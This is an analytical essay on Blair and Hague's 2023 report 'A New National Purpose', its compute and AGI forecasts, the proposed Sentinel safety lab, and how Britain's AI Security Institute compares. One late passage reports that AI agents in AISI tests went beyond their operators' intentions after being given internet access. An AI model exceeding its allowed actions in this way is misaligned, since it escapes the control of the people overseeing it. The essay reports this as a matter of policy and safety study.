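# Blair and Hague's 2023 report on AI for Britain, "A New National Purpose", and what came of it

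## Britain in spring 2023 and what the report expected of AI

*A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (2023) is a report by Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, and William Hague, who led the Conservative Party from 1997 to 2001. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), Blair's policy organisation, published it on 13 June 2023. It covers how the British state should prepare for artificial intelligence, and its central proposal is a national AI safety laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel.

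The cover names four authors: Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth. Seven more people appear as contributors. Blair and Hague signed the foreword, which has two versions. In the edition on TBI's website, they want a model of regulation "aligned with US standards". The PDF on Hague's site lacks that phrase and instead describes Britain "working with its allies".

Blair and Hague published their first joint report, on innovation, in February 2023. It called for a "strategic state" with science and technology at its core. The same month, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AI then moved quickly up the political agenda. On 14 March the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a system that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT had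 made such systems familiar to the public four months earlier. A review of the country's computing power was also published in March, and in April ministers launched the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million.

The government's main statement on regulation was a white paper of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, competition and data protection, who would each apply five broad principles in their own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a route to redress. Ministers planned no new law at first, but they left open the option of later requiring regulators to have regard to the principles. Blair and Hague classed this as a "sectoral" approach, close to the American one and unlike the European Union's AI Act, then in draft. They objected that government "cannot effectively regulate something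 it neither understands nor can predict". The strength of that objection depends on how fast AI was going to advance.

### Hedges about AGI and language models

"A New National Purpose" is urgent in tone but makes few firm predictions. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that nobody could forecast AI's progress precisely, unlike that of climate change or Covid-19, and they wanted ministers to rehearse several scenarios and not become "absorbed by point predictions". They gave no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described as AI able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, though they conceded that the term was "not tightly defined". They added that large language models might not lead to AGI at all, or might do so only after fundamental algorithmic advances.

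The missing definition of AGI still matters because two people could agree on a model's benchmark results and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed AGI-like qualities for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, pointed to benchmark results that showed many of the usual weaknesses as well as strengths.

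There is more evidence on language models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, makes its Claude models. Training starts with a large language model and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts to solve science problems or write code. The first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a nonprofit research institute, shows the best score on its combined index of capabilities rising by 14 points a year since then, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models could count as the algorithmic advance that the authors thought might be necessary, or as a continuation of language models. The forecast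 was hedged enough to fit either reading, so it earns only modest credit.

"A New National Purpose" was less guarded about where AI was heading. It described a world moving "closer to creating superintelligent machines" and called for Sentinel to judge when such capabilities might be two years away.

### The compute forecast

The most exact forecast in "A New National Purpose" concerns compute, the computing power used to train a model. The report called growth in compute "the primary driver of progress" at the frontier and estimated that compute was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate it would double twenty times in ten years, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the report predicted that models a decade later would be trained with a million times more compute.

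They added that this rate was "unlikely to fully hold", and offered a second calculation based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, five doublings in ten years would make the same models 32 times (2⁵) cheaper to train.

The two numbers measure different things, so the second is not a cautious version of the first. The million is the growth in the size of a training run, which depends on how many chips a company buys and how long it runs them, as well as on how good the chips are. The 32 is the fall in the price of a fixed amount of calculation. Together, they show why the authors doubted the faster rate. If runs grow a millionfold while calculation becomes 32 times cheaper, the largest run costs 2²⁰ ÷ 2⁵, or 32,768, times as much. Starting from $100 million for GPT-4, that comes to more than $3 trillion for one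 model.

The price forecast has done well so far. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Ten years at that pace would make the same training run about 54 times cheaper. But the data cover a short period, and progress was uneven. Prices barely improved until mid-2024, and most of the gain came with a single generation of Nvidia chips, Blackwell.

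It is harder to say whether training runs have grown as fast as the authors expected. They expected the largest run to double in size every six months, which is the same as growing fourfold each year. That makes seven doublings from June 2023 to December 2026, so the largest run should now be 2⁷ = 128 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI found about that pace in its 2022 research, and recommended a figure of four to five times a year in a later review of frontier training runs. Its current estimate for leading language models is five times a year since 2020. On that evidence, the authors' figure was slightly too low.

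The training compute of individual models is evidence against them. Researchers count this compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and GPT-4 is usually estimated to have used about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, relays a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra, which is based on Epoch AI's estimates and is a little under 50 times the GPT-4 figure. Epoch AI's summary of its key findings, which may predate the GPT-6 Astra estimate, still lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known run at 5 × 10²⁶, or about 24 times the GPT-4 figure.

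The size of the forecast's error depends on the date it is measured from. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, three months before the report came out.

| Counting from | Doublings by December 2026 | Growth at the report's rate | Implied size of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, end of GPT-4's training | 8.7 | about 406 times | 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
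| March 2023, GPT-4's release | 7.5 | about 181 times | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| June 2023, the report's publication | 7 | 128 times | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The forecast is too high by a factor of roughly three to nine when compared with the largest estimate, about 10²⁷. If the count starts in 2020, the forecast is too low. Epoch AI estimates that growth among the five largest language models since then has been about 10,000 times, while doubling every six months would have given around 2,800 times. GPT-4 was an unusually large step, which any count starting from it leaves out.

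None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty in the data. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that nearly all the leading models of the past year have no estimate. A much larger training run could therefore have gone uncounted. Growth since June 2023 seems to have been roughly as fast as the authors expected, and probably somewhat slower.

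*A New National Purpose* also claimed that compute was the main driver of progress. In December 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under five times the compute used for GPT-4. The figure includes the reinforcement learning stage, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. If models so far ahead of GPT-4 needed so little extra compute, better methods must account for a good deal of the improvement. The report did expect algorithms to make compute go further, but ranked that second. Ritchie thinks nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can yet tell how much of the progress came from compute and how much from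 know-how, and that the split matters because progress that depends on compute has to wait for chip factories, data centres and electricity grids.

The ten-year figure is for June 2033. The largest training run now uses about 10²⁷ FLOP, and to reach a million times GPT-4's compute by then it would have to grow about 4.7 times a year, faster than the rate the authors started with. Epoch AI thinks present trends can last until 2030, but its data suggest that chip supply and training time could limit growth. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, so a run growing nearly twice as fast would need an ever larger share of the world's supply. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI's analysis suggests that runs could stop getting longer after 2027, and developers would then need more chips to keep up the pace.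 Developers may also run short of text. Parekh cites an Epoch AI projection that they will have used up the stock of public human writing some time between 2026 and 2032.

### GPT-4 and AlphaGo

To show the growth in compute, the authors wrote that GPT-4 had used about 200 times as much as the AlphaGo program that beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo, trained several versions whose compute differs by a factor of more than a hundred.

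The version that played Lee took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual estimate, so GPT-4 took around 11,000 times as much. AlphaGo Master, which beat a string of top professionals online at the turn of 2017, took about 1.5 × 10²³, and GPT-4 took 140 times that. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games and took an estimated 3.4 × 10²³, about a sixtieth of GPT-4's total. The figure of 200 is therefore reasonable for Master but too low by a factor of about 55 for the program that the authors named.

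The authors could have caught the error by checking it against their own growth rate of one doubling every six months. Seven years separate the match against Lee from the release of GPT-4, which at that rate is 14 doublings, or growth of 16,384 times. A ratio of 200 would mean a doubling only every 11 months. The error understates past growth, so it did not inflate the authors' case.

### Billion-dollar training runs

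*A New National Purpose* said that training a model such as OpenAI's cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, and that billion-dollar runs were "on the near-term horizon". By the strictest measure available, no run had cost a billion dollars by the summer of 2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions, about ten times as much as GPT-4. On this accounting, GPT-4 cost tens of millions, so the report's starting figure was also too high.

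Whether a training run has cost a billion dollars depends partly on how the cost is counted. Poleg's chart includes energy and the share of the chips' life that each run uses, but not the price of buying a whole cluster. It also ends before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the gaps that Ritchie describes apply to costs as much as to compute. The companies can certainly afford a billion-dollar run. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. That money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it doesn't show what any one model cost. A billion-dollar run may already have happened, but if "near-term" meant two or three years, the public record does not confirm the forecast.

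In the same passage, Blair and Hague expected that as costs fell, developers would use as much compute on many other algorithms as GPT-4 had needed. This less noticed prediction has come true. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month.

### Jobs, agents, robots and DeepMind

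*A New National Purpose* predicted that AI, unlike earlier waves of technology, would automate cognitive tasks. It concluded that "the impact will be hardest on professional jobs", a particular danger for Britain's service economy. The prediction about cognitive tasks looks sound. AI now does part of the research that goes into building AI, which is some of the most highly paid professional work, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publicly tracking that share. But automating these tasks does not necessarily reduce professional jobs, because a tool that speeds up a professional's work can lead an employer to want either fewer professionals or more.

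In 2023 the authors had evidence about productivity but not about job losses. They cited gains of 55% for software developers using a coding assistant and 14% for call-centre workers using ChatGPT. Their footnote for the second figure cites an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on writing tasks, but the 14% comes from a study of customer-support staff by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which novices gained most. These findings do not support a forecast about who would lose work. British payroll and vacancy figures by occupation could test such a forecast if the test separated the effects of AI from those of interest rates, employers' taxes and the hiring boom after the pandemic.

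Blair and Hague were more worried than most politicians of the time about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own initiative rather than only advising a person. They wrote that agentic AI "may ultimately prove too dangerous" for anyone to be allowed to develop it to high capability. Companies developed it anyway, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents in the near future, if they run on cheap models. The worry has since spread to the developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on pacing frontier development, and Kaplan argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no laboratory would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Because Blair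 and Hague wrote "may ultimately", events cannot yet prove them wrong. They were right to distinguish AI that acts from AI that assists, at a time when, as they complained, public debate treated AI as one thing.

"A New National Purpose" made an even weaker prediction about robotics, calling it "not inconceivable" that the next transformative moments would come from AI in the physical world. The next large step in Epoch AI's index came from reasoning models, which are software. Developers have still put great effort into physical AI. Parekh notes that Nvidia trained its Cosmos models, which simulate physical surroundings for robots and vehicles, on 20 million hours of video. The report's practical point, that Britain did not rank among the top 15 countries for adopting industrial robots, does not depend on when a breakthrough comes.

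Blair and Hague's remark on Google DeepMind was more a diagnosis than a forecast. They wrote that British AI was "overly dependent" on this one American-owned company and that, without a quick response, the country might never catch up. Three DeepMind employees appear in the report's acknowledgements. Little has changed at the top of the field. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the leading developers whose computing power it tracks. All five have American owners, and only DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. The list does not cover the smaller British companies that Blair and Hague also had in mind, such as Wayve in self-driving cars.

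### Statements too vague to score

Much of the report's most emphatic language cannot be tested. The foreword's claim that "Society is about to be radically reshaped" has no date or measure, so a reader in 2026 could defend or dismiss it equally easily. The comparison of AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine has the same problem, because both took decades to show their full effect. The warning that AI companies could become more powerful than any private organisation in history is also untestable, because it describes only a possibility.

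Blair and Hague's view of the economy looks more like a forecast. They borrowed the "productivity J-curve" from three economists, who argued that a major new technology first slows productivity growth and later raises it sharply. Blair and Hague thought the world "may well be" on such a path, but they did not say how long the slow phase should last. Weak growth in any given year therefore fits the theory as well as strong growth does, and only a long period without the upturn would count against it.

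## What the report recommended and how it was received

The main proposal in *A New National Purpose* assumed only that AI would keep changing faster than the civil service could follow, not that AGI would arrive by a certain date or that compute would rise a millionfold. Blair and Hague argued that government cannot regulate what it does not understand, and that the people who do understand advanced AI mostly work for private companies, where competition favours speed over safety. They concluded that the state needs research capacity of its own.

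### The argument for state research

As evidence for the first step, Blair and Hague cited the record of official advice. They wrote that the government's advisers had missed both the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was headline news. Recent AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, contained little or nothing about AGI or language models.

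Advisers had clearly missed something important, but this does not show that a regulator needs its own scientists. Medicines regulators approve some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show what the drugs do. They do need to be able to tell a good trial from a bad one. Blair and Hague also conceded that AI developers did not know the full extent of their own systems' abilities, so government scientists could hardly have promised to predict those abilities. The first step is therefore a more convincing argument for skilled testing than for trying to predict what AI systems will be able to do.

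Governments could also regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. At *Global AI Governance*, an event Chatham House held with Microsoft and TBI later in June 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a large model to a car engine. He said that a safe car needs a safe engine, but that how a company deploys the model matters most in practice. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie's 2026 appeal to Andy Burnham and the Labour Party, compares a model to an aeroplane instead, and argues that if an aeroplane's engineers gave it a one-in-five chance of crashing, the state would regulate its design as well as its use. The two comparisons suit different harms. A financial regulator can catch a biased lending decision where it happens, but a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any product, and that is the kind of danger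 that calls for a laboratory.

The second step was more about companies' incentives than their conduct, since the authors thought many of them had behaved very responsibly so far. Ritchie argues that AI companies believe their work might end civilisation and are pressing on regardless. But competition can also make companies want more rules. Nathan Benaich, an investor who spoke at the report's launch, warned in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* that large firms might favour a licensing system because it would burden their open-source competitors. A government without expertise would struggle to tell whether a rule protects the public or an established company. Benaich was content with Britain's reliance on existing regulators, but his warning supports the authors' case for independent knowledge.

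Ministers took advice from the industry. According to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and later described AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution. Hassabis had a stake in how ministers viewed AI, though he may have been right both times.

The third step is the least secure. A government can pay outside testers, oblige companies to disclose their results or borrow their staff, and Blair and Hague also wanted AI specialists to spend a year at a time in government. They went further because nobody yet knew which tests to require, and wrote that "regulation is research; research is regulation". A food inspector looks for known bacteria by a known method, but an AI inspector in 2023 would have had to invent the method, and perhaps invent it again for the next model. It therefore makes sense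 for rule-writers to work beside the people who devise the tests. But this makes the researchers less independent, because they may be reluctant to fail a model they helped a company to make safe.

National security concerns have since strengthened the argument. *24 months*, a 2026 essay on British AI sovereignty, argues that access to advanced AI matters as much as access to energy or ammunition because the leading models are already important in cyber attack and defence.

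### Sentinel's purpose and limits

Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to be a public laboratory with its own premises and strong links to companies. Its first objective would be to find ways to examine advanced AI systems, interpret what happens inside them, and control or contain them, while working out how to regulate them. Sentinel would also decide which evaluations, or structured tests of a model, to publish and which to keep secret. Secrecy is useful because a good score no longer shows that a model is safe if its developer trained it on the test questions.

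The second objective was to keep Britain and its partners well informed about the most advanced AI, so that they had a trusted source of advice. "A New National Purpose" recommended that Sentinel assess the most capable models, and not "push the frontier further in terms of capability absent safety improvements". Sentinel would have needed expert staff and a great deal of compute, but it would not have competed with OpenAI to release better chatbots.

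Under the third objective, Sentinel would support alternatives to large language models, above all algorithms whose workings people could understand and control. The authors feared that companies would invest in whatever sold best and neglect safer designs. They hoped that these algorithms, once scaled up, would match the abilities of ordinary models. A successful safe design could therefore have advanced the frontier too. This creates some tension with the second objective, whose wording allows such advances only if safety improves with them.

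The authors set four "red lines" and thought that Sentinel would probably fail if the government crossed them:

- It needed enough money to work at the cutting edge and the freedom to form partnerships quickly. The yardstick was DeepMind, which had spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's other AI researchers.
- It needed freedoms like those of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that Parliament exempted from many government rules, and the ability to recruit top technical staff.
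- Its leader had to be a technical expert, for example the head of a leading company's laboratory.
- It needed tight information security, to keep dangerous models from hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems.

The first condition ruled out the usual compromise of starting with a modest budget. Blair and Hague thought it better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter globally. Yet their report gave no budget for Sentinel, only DeepMind's as a reference, and proposed launching Sentinel with money from the Alan Turing Institute's AI work.

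### From laboratory to international regulator

Blair and Hague wrote that Sentinel would "loosely resemble" CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share machines that few could afford alone. It would also become the "brain" of a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Sentinel would begin by promoting good practice in the top companies. Within five years, or by about mid-2028 counting from publication, it would "form the international regulatory function across the AI ecosystem".

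CERN and the IAEA are difficult to combine in one institution. CERN does research and has no regulatory role. The IAEA can send inspectors because states have signed agreements to admit them, and it can measure uranium, which is scarce and hard to make usable. Anyone with a copy of an AI model can copy it again at almost no cost. The large clusters of chips used to train models are easier to find, and "A New National Purpose" called for companies to report training runs above a certain size and for compute providers to check the identity of their largest customers.

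To give Sentinel access to their models, companies could first pledge to hand over their code and other details, perhaps in return for public data to train on. If other countries supported the approach, the pledge could become a legal requirement. "A New National Purpose" also suggested international legislation to make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Another suggested rule would have required companies to put models above a capability threshold through Sentinel's evaluations before supplying them to member governments. As worded, this rule would have covered sales to governments but not releases to the public.

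Sentinel would have needed access to the best models to earn other countries' trust, but it could not have compelled that access without their trust. "A New National Purpose" proposed launching it at once and letting other countries join later. It promised not to charge foreign members a premium or to use membership as a bargaining chip, as had happened in the disputes over Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme.

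Blair and Hague's boldest suggestion for Sentinel, made in a single sentence, was that it could judge when superintelligence might be two years away and "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". Making that judgement is hard to reconcile with their warning against point predictions, though a two-year forecast based on tests of existing models is more modest than a ten-year one. They did not say what finding would trigger a slowdown, who would order it, or what would happen if American or Chinese companies refused.

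### James Phillips and the origin of Sentinel

The idea for Sentinel probably owes most to James Phillips, one of the report's four authors. He is a neuroscientist who advised Boris Johnson on science and technology in Downing Street and, according to Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, helped to create ARIA. That background would explain why ARIA's freedoms became one of the red lines. Before the report came out, Phillips had published an essay on securing liberal democratic control of AGI. The report cites the essay for a different point, that in 2026 the British state would have only about as much compute as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022. The essay is probably connected with Sentinel, because they share an author and a subject, but the footnote alone does not prove it.

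In October 2023, Phillips warned in The Spectator Australia that AI companies could end up "marking their own homework" and raised the possibility of an international laboratory, so that no single company would control development. In the British edition, he added that the government could promote a cap on the compute used to train models.

Sentinel was one forerunner of a "CERN for AI", but the European Union had already considered something similar. The proposal also changed Blair and Hague's emphasis. In February 2023 they had called for the government to lead the development of "sovereign general-purpose AI systems". In June they kept a small version of that plan, a publicly funded language model for researchers, but focused mainly on testing and control.

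### The other recommendations

Blair and Hague also wanted the prime minister to take direct charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce, and they asked for ten times more accelerators, the chips used to train AI, than ministers had planned. They proposed an AI regulator in the medium term, a new United Nations framework on the most urgent dangers, and a larger budget for ARIA. They also called for two-year fellowships for scientists to learn a second field and an agency to buy untested technology for public services. To deal with AI's effects on politics and work, they proposed labels on deepfakes and a ban on them in political advertising, a live dashboard of jobs disrupted by AI, and plans for a retraining fund.

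### The response in June 2023

Most early coverage was respectful. The Independent's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI* summarised the proposals and quoted the lead author, Macon-Cooney, as saying "We're racing against time". The trade publication Verdict presented the report as a blow to Sunak, who had praised Britain's approach when he opened London Tech Week the day before. Verdict gave the report the title of its February predecessor. On the day of publication Starmer, then leader of the opposition, promised stronger regulation than the government's.

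Ministers received the report politely. At the Chatham House event, Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, called it "compelling" on the promise of AI and the need for Britain to stay at the forefront. In the same speech she defended the government's white paper and did not commit to Sentinel.

The sharpest reply came from the Alan Turing Institute, whose AI work the report recommended winding down. Its director, Adrian Smith, told Times Higher Education (*Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, 2023) that the report's comments on the institute were "ill-informed" and that TBI had not sought a wide range of opinions. He had an obvious interest in defending the institute, but he was partly right about consultation. The acknowledgements include researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, but nobody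 listed as speaking for the Turing.

Benaich liked the report's criticism of the Alan Turing Institute and its call for large investment, but not its concern about human extinction. He wrote in Air Street Press that nobody had shown a path from existing systems to a "God-like AI" bent on destruction. Among people who followed AI safety, one supporter thought the report was the most comprehensive set of policy proposals he had seen, and singled out its proposed laboratory, Sentinel. A sceptic asked what British taxpayers would get for their money, and why a state that could not keep hospital waiting times down should expect to regulate the world's most complicated technology.

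### Vagueness, British influence and cost

In *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, Smith (2023) pressed Blair for practical details and got few. Asked how an AI tutor could be safe for children when language models invent facts, Blair said he was not sure and wanted policymakers to talk in depth with the people building the technology. He was just as unsure how to enforce labels on deepfakes when people can make deepfakes with open-source tools and remove watermarks with ordinary software, though he expected strong penalties.

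"A New National Purpose" acknowledged in its introduction that nobody in 2023 could write a definitive plan. That is a reasonable defence for Sentinel's research, whose purpose was to find out what works, but a weaker one for the deepfake labels, which the report proposed as a legal requirement. The report was more specific about labels than Blair was. It named an industry standard for recording where an image came from and asked companies to build hidden signals into their output. Neither measure would bind someone who runs an open model at home.

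Blair and Hague argued that Britain could have influence because the United States would hesitate to do public-sector AI research, the European Union lacked the talent, and DeepMind's headquarters had drawn exceptional people to London. The last point is in tension with their complaint that Britain depended too much on DeepMind, because an American owner can move or redirect the company that was supposed to give Britain its advantage. Blair was more cautious at Chatham House, where he called British leadership "completely possible" but said that the country could not devise its own rules and insulate itself, and would need the United States and the European Union as partners.

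Later assessments have been less hopeful about British power. In March 2026 the Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argued that Britain lacked the scale and capital to compete with the United States or China at the frontier. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) proposed that Britain aim to be "the best of the rest". Neither judgement refutes the case for Sentinel, which was meant to examine leading models, not build them. But a tester's influence depends on developers and other governments accepting its findings, and a country with no leading developer has less to bargain with. A bolder guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI argues that Britain is uniquely placed to lead an international prohibition on superintelligence.

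The sceptic challenged the same ambition with a comparison to nuclear power. He argued that nuclear regulation had left most Western countries without affordable reactors while North Korea and Pakistan obtained bombs. His complaint about reactors concerns national safety rules more than the IAEA, the body the authors had in mind, but the one about bombs does apply to their ambition, since it shows how an international inspector can fail when a determined government refuses to cooperate.

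"A New National Purpose" called for extra resources on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway, or Labour's planned green investment fund. Verdict reported that Hague suggested the country might come to wonder about spending £100 billion on a railway and £1 billion on a supercomputer. The report proposed moving money from other projects to avoid a sharp rise in debt, but did not say which ones. It estimated that the government was investing £200 million to £300 million a year in AI. A Sentinel with DeepMind's old budget would have cost three to five times that amount. Benaich thought such ambition necessary and pointed out that Anthropic had urged the United States to spend $4 billion over three years on a single cluster of 100,000 chips.

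British taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay to start the laboratory when safer AI would benefit every country. Blair and Hague expected Britain to gain talent, start-ups and a market for AI assurance, the business of checking that systems are safe, but they did not estimate how large the return would be.

### Industry ties and Larry Ellison

Eight of the 18 people thanked in the acknowledgements worked for companies or investors. Three were from DeepMind, two were from Faculty, a British firm that builds AI systems for government and business, and one each came from the chip designer Graphcore, the defence company Helsing and Benaich's fund, Air Street Capital. Blair and Hague recommended that the government buy AI, help British chip designers and take more advice from leading technology companies, all of which could have benefited some of these firms.

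Readers cannot tell from an acknowledgement what advice a person gave or whether the authors took it, and the same companies would have disliked some of the proposals. DeepMind would have had to report large training runs and might have had to hand over its code. A more serious problem with the argument is that the authors wanted state expertise because company experts have conflicts of interest, yet they also wanted a leader from the industry and regular exchanges of staff. They proposed a code of conduct to limit regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but asked that it not be "onerous".

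Critics of TBI have focused on its largest donor, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing to governments. His foundation was already giving the institute tens of millions of dollars when the report appeared. The critics argue that this funding gives TBI a motive to recommend that governments buy more computing and join up more of their data. TBI says it keeps its intellectual independence over its policy work.

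*A New National Purpose* does not mention Ellison, Oracle or TBI's donors. Oracle could have gained from the report's proposals for a government cloud and for sharing data between departments, but the proposed checks on large compute customers would have made more work for cloud companies. These mixed effects are not evidence that Ellison shaped the recommendations. The conflict of interest exists whether or not he did, and readers in 2023 could have judged it better if the report had disclosed it.

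## The Taskforce and the AI Security Institute compared with Sentinel

Britain had a public laboratory for testing advanced AI less than five months after Blair and Hague called for one, but the order of events limits how much credit they can claim.

### The Taskforce came before the report

The Foundation Model Taskforce was already two months old when the report came out. On 12 June, the day before publication, Sunak told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models. On 18 June his government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth had by then agreed to give up his holdings in companies that build large AI models. Five days was very little time to choose a chair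 and settle his conflicts of interest, so the search almost certainly began before the report appeared.

Blair and Hague took the Taskforce's existence for granted and advised on how to run it. They wanted it to report directly to the prime minister, work in two phases, have freedom over hiring and spending, and receive more money. The announcement of Hogarth's appointment matched about half of these recommendations. He would report to the prime minister, but also to the technology secretary. He would have the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The funding stayed at an initial £100 million. The government announced no phases, only a focus on safety research before a global summit that autumn. Ministers could have made any of these decisions without the report.

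### From the Taskforce to AISI

The Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would have an AI Safety Institute (AISI), and he launched it on 2 November at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes a case for it close to Blair and Hague's. It argues that companies did their own safety research but followed no common standard, that only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for threats to national security, and that governments had to understand AI better before they could regulate it well. Sunak later told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that companies could not "mark their own homework", the image that Phillips had used in 2023. The phrase is common in British politics, so it is better evidence of agreement than of influence.

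According to its *Fourth progress report*, by May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, had announced an office in San Francisco and had released Inspect, a free software platform for testing models. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted the name to reflect a focus on crime and national security, including cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

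Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and that month abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI had been part of. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, though AISI's website still describes it as part of DSIT. The minister in charge is Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who attends Cabinet. AISI is now close to the prime minister, where Blair and Hague wanted the Taskforce to be, but it got there three years later, in a general reorganisation of Whitehall.

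### AISI and Sentinel side by side

| | Sentinel, as proposed in June 2023 | AISI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test, understand and control advanced AI, and work out how to regulate it | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and develop ways to reduce them |
| Budget | No figure, but DeepMind's £1 billion a year as the yardstick | No separate figure in the latest announcement, which puts £500 million into AI testing and cyber defence together |
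| Staff | Top technical researchers, number not stated | More than 100 technical staff |
| Freedom to hire | Freedoms like those Parliament gave ARIA | A start-up structure inside government, with no law of its own |
| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a leading laboratory | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| Access to models | Company pledges, possibly followed by a legal duty | Voluntary agreements |
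| Regulatory power | The core of an international regulator within five years | None |
| International role | A laboratory that other countries could join | One of several cooperating national institutes |
| Alternative kinds of AI | A main objective | Not in its stated mission, which covers safeguards, alignment and control |

The budget is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. Even if AISI received the whole £500 million, it would get only half of what DeepMind used to spend in a year. But Bloomberg has called it the best-funded state-backed AI body in the world. AISI has become important on much less than DeepMind's budget, which suggests that Blair and Hague overestimated the cost of testing models, though not necessarily the cost of inventing safer ones.

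Blair and Hague also seem to have overestimated the need for a famous scientist in charge. Hogarth was an investor, and de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI before joining AISI. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff nevertheless include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than private companies.

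AISI has a weaker record on security, which Blair and Hague treated as a condition of success. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AISI was one of several organisations whose AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions during tests that summer. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, published the results of an investigation and began to tighten its controls. Narayan said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. AISI should have had those controls already, because its job includes containing dangerous systems.

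### What AISI's tests can find

AISI measures how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking. Results it published in May 2026 showed, as Narayan told Parliament, that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a rate of more than fivefold a year. The most recent models were well above the trend. The trend does not show how often real attacks would succeed, because breaking into a well-guarded company is different from completing a test task.

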